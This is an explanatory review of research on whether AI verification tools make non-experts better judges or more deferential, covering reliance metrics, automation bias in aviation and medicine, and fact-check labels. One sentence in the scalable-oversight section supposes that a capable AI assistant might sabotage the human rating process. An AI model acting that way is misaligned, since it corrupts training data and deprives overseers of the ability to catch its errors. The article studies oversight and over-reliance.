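# Does AI verification make non-experts better judges or more deferential?

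## What is the difference between judging better and deferring to a better tool?

A verification tool is an AI system that helps a person decide whether a claim, an answer or a piece of work is correct. Examples include a chatbot that someone asks about a news story, software that puts warning labels on social media posts, and an assistant that searches the web for evidence and gives a verdict. In many experiments across psychology, human-computer interaction and AI safety, people who use such tools often become more accurate. They may be getting better at telling what is correct from what isn't, or they may be adopting the answers, including the mistakes, of a tool that is right more often than they are.

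According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of US adults use AI chatbots for at least one health or medical reason. Suppose a person with pancreatic cancer has heard that patients should avoid high-fat foods, and checks this with an AI system. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave that advice. According to Search Engine Journal, a director of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called it "completely incorrect". Google disputes the reporting and says that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots.

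A patient who accepts such a summary without checking it ends up with a false and possibly dangerous belief. Another patient, who opens the linked sources and finds that they do not support the summary, may avoid that belief. When the summary is right, both patients end up with the same correct belief, so an observer who sees only their answers can tell them apart only when the tool is wrong.

### The terms

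Both patients are non-experts, meaning they lack specialist knowledge of the subject. Most of the evidence concerns such people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, 20 of which tested novices.

Deference means adopting the tool's verdict because the tool gave it, without assessing the grounds. Experimenters cannot directly observe people's reasons for accepting a verdict, but they can observe how often people end up right. Over-reliance means following the tool where it is wrong, and experimenters measure it by how much worse people do on the tool's errors than they would unaided. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the tool where it is right. Deference is an obvious cause of over-reliance, and so is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take the absence of a warning as a sign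 that nothing is wrong, instead of checking for oneself. But a person can also over-rely without deferring, for example by carefully assessing a tool's explanation, finding it convincing and giving up a correct answer.

Researchers use the term "over-reliance" in different ways, and Raees and Papangelis found no agreed measure of whether people rely on AI in the right places. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as following a tool more often than it is right, across all of a person's decisions. In the paper's example, a tool is right on 7 of 10 questions and a person follows it on 7 of 10. If those seven include all three of the tool's errors, the person has followed every piece of bad advice and scores 40%, but still does not count as over-reliant. Measuring separately how often people follow the tool when it is wrong would reveal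 the problem.

Studies of misinformation also measure discernment, which is the share of true claims a person believes minus the share of false claims they believe. A reader who believes 80% of true headlines and 30% of false ones has a discernment of 50 points. Suppose a warning label makes this reader more sceptical of all headlines, and the shares fall to 60% and 10%. The reader now believes fewer falsehoods, but discernment is still 50 points because the reader is no better at telling true from false. The measure doesn't separate claims the tool got right from claims it got wrong, so a reader can gain discernment by copying a good tool.

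Complementarity means that a person and a tool together are more accurate than either alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a screening tool for dengue fever, which should ideally make diagnoses more accurate than either the user's judgment or the tool's advice. A person who always agrees with the tool cannot achieve this.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise more capable AI systems. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Another is consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers train AI systems on human ratings, so unreliable ratings can reward output that looks good but isn't. An AI assistant can help raters with work that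 is too hard for them, but it has its own weaknesses, and a sufficiently capable one might sabotage the rating process. A rater who copies the assistant passes its errors into training, so oversight needs people who catch at least some of them.

### A formula for assisted accuracy

A person's accuracy with a tool is a weighted average of two rates. Call the tool's own accuracy q. Let a_R stand for the person's accuracy on the claims that the tool gets right, and a_W for the person's accuracy on the claims that it gets wrong. The person's overall accuracy A is then:

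A = q·a_R + (1−q)·a_W

In an invented example, a tool judges 100 claims and gets 80 right. Three people judge the same claims. One works unaided, one always follows the tool, and one weighs the tool's answer against other grounds. The last column of the table shows the results if the tool's accuracy falls to 50% while each person's a_R and a_W stay the same.

| Person | Correct on the 80 claims the tool gets right | Correct on the 20 claims the tool gets wrong | Accuracy when q = 80% | Accuracy when q = 50% |
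|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works unaided | 56 | 14 | 70% | 70% |
| Always follows the tool | 80 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Weighs the tool's answer | 72 | 14 | 86% | 80% |

When the tool is 80% accurate, a person who follows it scores ten points higher than an unaided person. Per 100 questions, the follower gains 24 correct answers where the tool is right and loses 14 where it is wrong. A person who weighs the tool's answers gains 16 and loses none, and so scores six points higher than the follower. When the tool gets worse, the follower drops to 50%, 20 points below the unaided person, while the weigher still scores higher than both.

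The example also gives the strongest argument for deference. The follower has a higher a_R than the weigher, who rejects eight correct verdicts. As q rises, the weigher rejects more correct verdicts and has fewer errors to catch. The two score the same when the tool is right 87.5% of the time. At 95%, the follower scores 95% and the weigher 89%. Anyone with good reason to think a tool is that accurate on the kind of question at hand will be right more often by following it.

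Weighing a tool's advice case by case can improve accuracy only if some of the tool's errors are systematic. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. If all of a tool's errors are random, nobody can tell its good advice from its bad, so the most accurate policy is to always follow the tool if it is better than the person on average, and never follow it if it is worse.

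Deferring to a tool on every question requires knowing its accuracy, q. Accuracy on last year's questions or on the maker's benchmark may not carry over to a new topic or a harder case, and a user who always defers gets no warning when it falls. This problem is worse in scalable oversight, where a large part of the job is finding out how far an AI system deserves trust.

The example makes two simplifications that matter when reading real studies. First, it assumes that a_R and a_W stay the same when the tool gets worse, but people adjust. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI agents and under-relied on less skilled ones. The 50% column therefore shows how a decline in the tool would affect each person if nobody noticed it. Second, the example assumes that the unaided person is right on 70% of claims whether the tool judges them correctly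 or not. Real claims that a tool gets wrong tend to be harder for people too. On a set of difficult sentences that Jain and colleagues gave to crowdworkers, unaided raters were right on 71.3% of those the AI system judged correctly and 61.5% of those it judged wrongly. A measure of over-reliance therefore needs the unaided score on the same errors as its baseline. If assisted people are right on 60% of the claims the tool gets wrong, the tool could have done serious harm or none, depending on how they would have scored alone.

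### Measures that use a first answer

The accuracy formula uses only final answers, so it doesn't distinguish a person who changed their answer to match the tool's from one who had the same answer all along. Schemmer and colleagues argue that this distinction also matters for blame, because a wrong decision someone made because of a tool's advice differs from one they would have made anyway.

Their remedy comes from older psychological research on advice between people, which calls the decision-maker the judge and the source of advice the advisor. The participant first answers alone. Then the advice appears, and the participant gives a final answer, which may be the same or different. The measures leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, since nobody can say in those cases who relied on whom. For questions with two possible answers, four outcomes remain:

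- The person starts wrong, the tool is right, and the person switches. Schemmer and colleagues call this correct AI reliance.
- The person starts wrong, the tool is right, and the person stays put. This is under-reliance.
- The person starts right, the tool is wrong, and the person stays put. This is correct self-reliance.
- The person starts right, the tool is wrong, and the person switches. This is over-reliance.

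Two ratios summarise them. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the tool's answer, among those where the person started wrong and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person keeps their own answer, among those where the person started right and the tool was wrong. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both. Both ratios require the person's first answer, because without it an experimenter cannot know which cases offered a chance to be corrected or misled.

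For the 100 claims, suppose all three people would have started with the unaided person's answers: 24 wrong among the 80 claims the tool gets right, and 14 right among the 20 it gets wrong. The follower always switches to the tool's answer, so their relative AI reliance is 1 and their relative self-reliance is 0. Someone who ignores the tool scores 0 and 1. The weigher accepts 16 of the 24 useful corrections and rejects all 14 misleading ones, scoring 0.67 and 1.

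Schemmer and colleagues also derive from these counts that a person beats the tool only if the right answers they keep against bad advice outnumber the good corrections they turn down. The weigher keeps 14 and turns down 8, which puts the weigher six points above the tool. If the tool were 95% accurate, the same habits would keep 3.5 right answers per hundred and turn down 9.5 good corrections, leaving the weigher six points below it.

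In one experiment, about 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. Participants who saw only the classifier's verdict accepted 29.59% of its good corrections (relative AI reliance) and kept 71.87% of their own right answers when it was wrong (relative self-reliance). This looks more like caution than skill, and their overall accuracy fell from 55.50% before the advice to 53.94% after it. Participants who said they trusted the tool more accepted more of its good corrections and also gave up more of their own right answers. They followed the tool more often but were no better at choosing when to follow it.

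An intervention can also raise one ratio while lowering the other, so reporting only the one that rose would make it look like a success. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several ways of explaining a tool's advice. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The ranges are wide, so the sizes of the effects are very uncertain, but the directions are clear.

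Some common measures of reliance cannot distinguish better judgment from deference. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer to the tool's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move toward the tool's answer on a numerical scale. A high switch fraction is good only if the tool was right.

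Over-reliance also depends on the kind of bad advice people get. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. When teams started out correct, wrong advice misled them only 1.7% of the time, but the figure rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

Asking participants for a first answer changes the task, as Schemmer and colleagues admit. People who have committed to an answer may cling to it, and people who have already thought about a question are better prepared to resist bad advice. Either effect would make participants look less reliant on AI than they would be at home, and the researchers suspect this helps explain their low figure for AI reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions don't include this step, such as when a patient types a question into a search engine and sees the AI summary before forming any view. Of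 the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 nonetheless recorded a first answer, only 4 showed the advice from the start, and some did both.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to estimate missing first answers from a control group that never saw the tool. If 40% of unaided people disagree with the tool on a given case, but only 25% of people with the advice do, then the advice has changed the answers of 15 out of every 40 people who would have disagreed, an acceptance rate of 37.5%. Averaging these rates separately for the tool's right and wrong answers gives figures much like Schemmer's ratios, but they are less precise because they describe groups and can't show which individuals changed their answers.

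### Four comparisons

Studies of verification tools compare a person's assisted accuracy with different baselines, and a result that answers one question well may provide no evidence on the others.

Many studies compare people who have the tool with people who do not. This is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to offer a tool or nothing. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found that people with AI help outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But the follower in the 100-claim example also does better with the tool than without it, so people can improve on their unaided work without doing any judging.

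Comparing the assisted person with the tool alone measures what the person contributes. Someone who always follows the tool scores zero, and a positive score means the person corrected more of the tool's errors than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues used a slightly stricter standard, comparing the combination with the better of the person alone and the tool alone, and found that combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average. When people were better than the AI system to begin with, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI system was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

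Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two results from a single experimental design that illustrate the difference. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 90%. Using the AI made people more accurate in both tasks, by 14 points and 9 points, but the combination beat the AI alone only on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule advice about it. If they are right, non-experts are likely to be worse at knowing when to overrule a verification tool, since they use it because they are not good at the task. The pooled data fit this hypothesis but do not test it directly.

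The comparison with the tool alone can mislead in both directions. A person who falls short of a very accurate tool may still be catching many of its errors, as the weigher does at 95%. And someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will sometimes beat the tool by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the odds for ten questions, where the tool is right on seven and a person follows it on seven picked at random. The person beats the tool only if it was right on at least six of the seven they followed, and the chance of that is 22 in 120, or about 18%. A short experiment with one lucky group can therefore appear to show complementarity even if the participants cannot tell good advice from bad.

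The right/wrong split gives people's accuracy separately for the items the tool got right (a_R) and the items it got wrong (a_W). Of the four comparisons, it comes closest to separating better judgment from deference. A hypothetical case in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* shows why. A tool is right on 7 of 10 questions, and two different forms of help each bring people to 6 correct answers out of 10. With the first, people follow the tool on only three questions, all of which it got right, and overrule all three of its errors. With the second, they follow it on nine questions, including all three errors. Overall accuracy is 60% both times, but accuracy on the tool's errors is 100% with the first form of help and 0% with the second.

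A recent experiment found a milder version of this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI system that draws on more than one kind of input, with and without plain-language explanations. The explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the system appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people were no better at rejecting wrong advice, which they overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more willing to follow the system whether it was right or wrong, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

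Splitting items by whether the tool's final verdict was correct requires a separate unaided baseline for each half, for the reason given above. The split also doesn't account for the tool's evidence, which can be good even when the verdict is wrong. Jain and colleagues note that people in their own study who did well on the tool's errors may have resisted the tool, or may have learned from the sound parts of its output. Both are welcome if the goal is better judgment, but they call for different tools.

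These comparisons don't show what people retain once the tool is gone. Measuring that requires testing them again later without it. Schemmer and colleagues propose testing participants unaided before and after they work with an AI system, and counting the improvement as knowledge gained. The test needs a comparison group that practised for just as long without the tool, since people get better at most tasks by doing them. It measures only what people learned, not how well they judge the tool's answers while using it. Someone can weigh those answers sensibly every day without learning anything lasting, and someone who has learned a lot from the tool may still follow it too readily when it is there.

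### How the share of errors decides the result

Experimenters set q by choosing which items participants see, and this choice can determine whether following the tool raises or lowers accuracy. In the 100-claim example, participants who follow the tool would gain ten points of accuracy in a study where the tool is 80% accurate and lose twenty points in a study where it is 50% accurate, even though they behave the same way in both.

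The hotel-review classifier that Schemmer and colleagues used was 86% accurate. Each participant judged 16 reviews, so a representative sample would have contained about two errors per person, too few to measure anyone's response to bad advice. The researchers therefore picked eight reviews that the classifier got right and eight that it got wrong, which gave them reliable figures for both of their ratios. But participants were then taking advice from a tool that was right on only half of their reviews, without knowing how accurate it was.

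The overall result reflects that choice. Participants who saw only the verdict lost about a point and a half of accuracy after taking advice. A rough estimate for a representative sample assumes that their first answers were equally good on both halves and that they kept every answer the tool confirmed. Their reliance ratios then imply that they were right on about 69% of the reviews that the classifier got right and 40% of those it got wrong. Weighting the two equally gives 54%, very close to what the researchers observed. Weighting them 86 to 14, as in a representative sample, gives about 65%. If they had responded to advice in the same way, participants would have gained about nine points from the tool but still finished more than twenty points behind it.

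Real fact-checking data from Jain and colleagues show the same reversal. Their AI system rated 1,918 sentences and was right on 87.7% of them, while the majority vote of several unaided human raters was right on 80.6%. Someone who adopted all of the system's verdicts would have beaten the human vote by about seven points. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%, so deferring to it would have done worse by about eleven points. Those 280 are also the sentences for which a developer would most want a human opinion. Whether deference looks wise or foolish in a study therefore depends on what share of the sampled sentences are ones like these.

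Separate figures for a_R and a_W avoid much of this problem, because a reader can then put in the error rate of the tool actually in use. The calculation assumes that people treat a tool that errs once in twenty answers much as they treated one that erred every other time, and it cannot show whether they do.

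## Why do people follow automated advice when it is wrong?

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where automated aids are almost always right and a rare error can be fatal. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground.

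Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. An error of commission is following an automated aid's wrong instruction or warning, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a reader believes a false story because it carries no warning label.

Trained professionals also follow wrong automated advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. The pilots knew that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, then said in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that these pilots were also likely to "remember"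 expected cues that had not been there.

### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone.

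There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always accurate. The table shows the average number of events students got right. The unaided score in the third row follows from Skitka's other figures by subtraction.

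| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised overall accuracy by five points, but students who had it did much worse on the events it got wrong. They missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while unaided students missed 3%. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauge or map that contradicted the aid was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

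Someone who always followed the aid would have scored 88, almost the same as these students. The students caught between five and six of the aid's twelve errors, but they also got five events wrong that the aid had got right. If they had responded in the same way to a worse aid, it would have stopped helping them once it was wrong on more than about a fifth of events.

Unaided students got nearly all twelve of these events right, so checking the right gauge would usually have exposed the aid's mistake. A person checking a medical claim often has nothing as clear to check it against. The experiment is therefore better evidence on why people don't check automated advice than on how well they judge the evidence they find when they do.

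### Misuse, disuse and trust

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They trace much disuse to false alarms, which are common when designers ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 5% of normal hours. In a thousand hours it will go off about 51 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will usually be right to do so, but will miss the real fault.

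Lee and See explain both misuse and disuse of automation through trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

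Besides calibration on average, Lee and See want trust to have good "resolution", so that it changes when the automation's capability does, and "specificity", so that it attaches to particular functions. A user may correctly believe that a chatbot is right 80% of the time and still trust it as much on drug doses as on capital cities. Trust also doesn't fully determine behaviour, because people who distrust an aid may lack the time or confidence to do without it.

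### The proposed causes

Much of the evidence on causes comes from *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review of 74 papers selected from 13,821 retrieved. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the details.

**Saved effort.** The usual explanation is that checking takes work, which people avoid when they already have an answer. Skitka tested this indirectly by giving people the information they would otherwise have had to look for. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Two more studies, about a car and a nuclear power plant,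 also found no general preference for the computer, although students often favoured whichever source recommended taking action.

Skitka concludes that people in the simulator failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw. This is plausible, but the pilots with the false fire alarm also gave the sensible answer on paper after acting differently in the cockpit. The aid also didn't seem to free up much effort for other work, since students who had it reported trying just as hard as those without it and did no better at the joystick task.

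People with several tasks may not check the automated one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, arises when manual tasks compete with it for attention. Goddard reports one exception, in which harder trials improved performance, apparently because people inspected the data more closely. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) adds that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and cites an earlier review that linked it to how hard the automation's output is to verify. This link matters more for verification tools than the cockpit findings do, because someone checking a single claim has few competing tasks but may find the claim very hard to check.

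**People follow wrong advice partly because they believe the machine is more competent than they are.** Goddard considers trust possibly the strongest driver of over-reliance. People rely less on an aid when they are confident in their own answer, and one study found that physicians were more likely to accept a system's advice when they were unsure of their diagnosis. Non-experts have good reason to be unsure, so this cause should affect them strongly. In the simulator, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.59). Yet on average, students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. People can apparently follow an aid's errors even while underestimating how good it is.

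**Diluted responsibility.** People tend to work less hard in groups, and they may treat an aid as another member of the team. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66. However, they answered after the flights, and someone who has just let the aid monitor the gauges is likely to agree, whatever their reason for doing so.

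Experiments that try to change people's sense of responsibility give weaker support, and this cause has the least consistent support of the five. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the second person made no difference to either kind of error. In the pilot study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who felt accountable anyway checked more and made fewer errors. Goddard found two other studies in which imposed accountability did make people more vigilant. But Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (2026), cites one in which people who felt more responsible relied more on an algorithm.

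Each correct answer from a tool gives people more reason to expect that checking the next one will be a waste of time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

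Studies that vary an aid's reliability give more direct evidence. Goddard reports that people monitor an aid less well when it is highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they become more vigilant when its reliability changes over time. Experiments with an error-prone tool therefore probably underestimate how often people will follow a better tool's rare mistakes.

These causes call for different remedies, so Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance". They argue that the term encourages people to treat varied errors as one problem and to prescribe training for all of them. A second result from Skitka's experiment with pairs supports their argument. Students who had learned about both kinds of error followed 2.6 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

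### Rejecting advice that is right

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid relying on algorithms even when they outperform people. Macnamara lists several reasons for it: unlike most algorithms, people can usually explain their decisions, have reputations to protect and can take responsibility. It is most likely in tasks that people are used to seeing humans do, and less likely when there are clear, objective criteria for a good answer. Visible mistakes also contribute, and Romeo and Conti note that an automated system's first failure can be particularly damaging to trust.

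In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that underestimating AI is now the bigger problem, because AI systems have become so accurate. People responsible for a decision want to contribute something, and they underestimate the AI even after seeing statistics on its accuracy. The article also cites evidence that people are more likely to dismiss advice if they think it comes from an AI. But Macnamara mentions studies of "algorithmic appreciation", in which people preferred an algorithm's output to a human's, and Goddard cites one in which people were inclined to trust an automated aid over a human one. The task and what people have seen the machine do seem to matter more than whether the advice comes from a machine.

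People can also fail to benefit from good advice without disliking algorithms. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have rejected the model's good answers or failed to elicit them.

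People can also follow automated advice too often when it is wrong and too rarely when it is right. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, people were about as likely to switch to the classifier's answer when it was wrong as when it was right.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Goddard pooled four experiments comparing clinicians who received wrong computer output with clinicians who received none. Three tested how clinicians read electrocardiograms, and the fourth tested whether nurses could spot errors in medication orders. Clinicians made the relevant error 54% of the time with the wrong output and 42% without it, so the output accounts for only about 12 of the 54 percentage points. The pooled relative increase in risk was 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

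Four other studies recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a computer system. Clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Where Goddard reports both gains and losses, the systems helped more often than they harmed. In one study, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one in 12% of cases and did the reverse in 6%. In another, the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% changed from right to wrong.

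Language models give longer and more fluent advice than those systems did. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted the model.

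Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the gap on the other half would be about 28 points. But the trial had no unaided group, so some of the gap may come from physicians losing the help of a correct recommendation. It therefore doesn't measure over-reliance as defined here.

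*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up trial. It gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The paper describes this as a way to preserve clinical judgment, but the ratings came from three other language models, so physicians could have improved by deferring to the ratings instead of to ChatGPT.

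Lay people seem to be more vulnerable to wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study that Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. When a language model explained the tool's answer, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% if the answer was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, this advice improves lay people's overall accuracy only when the tool is right more than about 62% of the time.

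Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was wrong, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while others treat it as part of the evidence. Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own view. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites the study as a reason to think that deference to AI depends on the user and the task and is not an inevitable result of exposure.

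### Losses against the better of the two

In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better, people who always followed it would have matched it, so the losses in those cases are mostly a sign of people relying on the AI too little, or overruling it in the wrong places, rather than of automation bias.

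The average gain over people working alone doesn't rule out automation bias either. In the flight simulator, the aid also improved people's total score, but it made them much worse when it was wrong.

Performance depended on the kind of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options, people and AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In tasks where people created something, the combination did 0.19 standard deviations better, although that gain could be due to chance. Checking whether a claim is true is a decision task. In over 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is also how people use most verification tools. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average poorly predicts the effect of any single tool.

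The experiments are all more than three years old, and today's AI systems are far stronger. On more and more tasks, the AI will be better than the person alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in that situation.

Romeo and Conti's later review covers 35 studies, 20 of them from 2023 and 2024, with 19,774 participants in total. They selected studies that focus on automation bias or over-reliance, so the review can't show whether those are more common than under-reliance. Their main finding is that explanations can make users more accepting of an AI system without making their decisions more accurate, especially when users have little experience or knowledge of AI. They think getting users to verify the output themselves is more promising.

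## Do AI fact-checks and warning labels help readers tell true from false?

A warning label is the simplest verification tool. A social media platform attaches a notice such as "false information" to a post, and readers get a verdict without asking for one. Most research on labels is about verdicts from professional fact-checkers, which provide a baseline for judging AI fact-checks.

### Labels from human fact-checkers

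On average, warning labels make readers less likely to believe and share false headlines. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw warning labels on most of the false posts, and others saw no labels. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Both figures are relative, so if 30% of readers believed a headline without a label, about 22% would believe it with one. An earlier review by Martel and Rand (2023), *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, found that labels generally work across party lines, although the size of the effect depends on the label's design and the post's content.

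Labels also work on people who say they distrust fact-checkers, though less well. Among the most distrustful participants, labels reduced belief in the headlines by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) lists several possible reasons. These people may trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check, in which case accepting a label is a form of deference. Or a warning may prompt them to reread the headline and find their own reasons to doubt it, which would be better judgment.

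Experiments with mistaken warnings help show whether labels make readers look more closely at a story or whether readers just follow the label. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites two studies in which mistaken warnings lowered people's trust in accurate content, known as the "tainted truth effect". Looking more closely at an accurate story shouldn't usually make it seem false, so at least some of those readers were probably following the label.

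### False stories without a label

Fact-checkers can't check everything, and readers may take a missing label as a sign that a story is true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in two experiments in *The Implied Truth Effect*. Believing a story because it has no label is an error of omission, like those of the flight-simulator students who missed events their aid did not announce.

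In the first experiment, 5,271 US residents rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines. One group saw no labels, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a label, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

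Pennycook and colleagues show that a perfectly rational reader would also believe unlabelled headlines more. In a simplified version of their model, a reader thinks that a headline has probability p of being true. The reader also thinks that fact-checkers have checked a share c of all headlines, never make mistakes and label only the false ones. If the headline has no label, the probability that it is true becomes:

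p / (p + (1−p)(1−c))

Suppose a headline has a 50% chance of being true, and fact-checkers label only the headlines they find to be false. If they have checked a tenth of all headlines, an unlabeled one has a 53% chance of being true. If they have checked three-quarters, the chance is 80%. If they also label the headlines they find to be true, a missing label means only that nobody has checked the headline, and the chance stays at 50%.

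Readers are right, on average, to believe unlabelled headlines more, because two-thirds of the unlabelled headlines in the experiment were true, compared with half of all the headlines. The harm comes from the false headlines that the fact-checkers missed.

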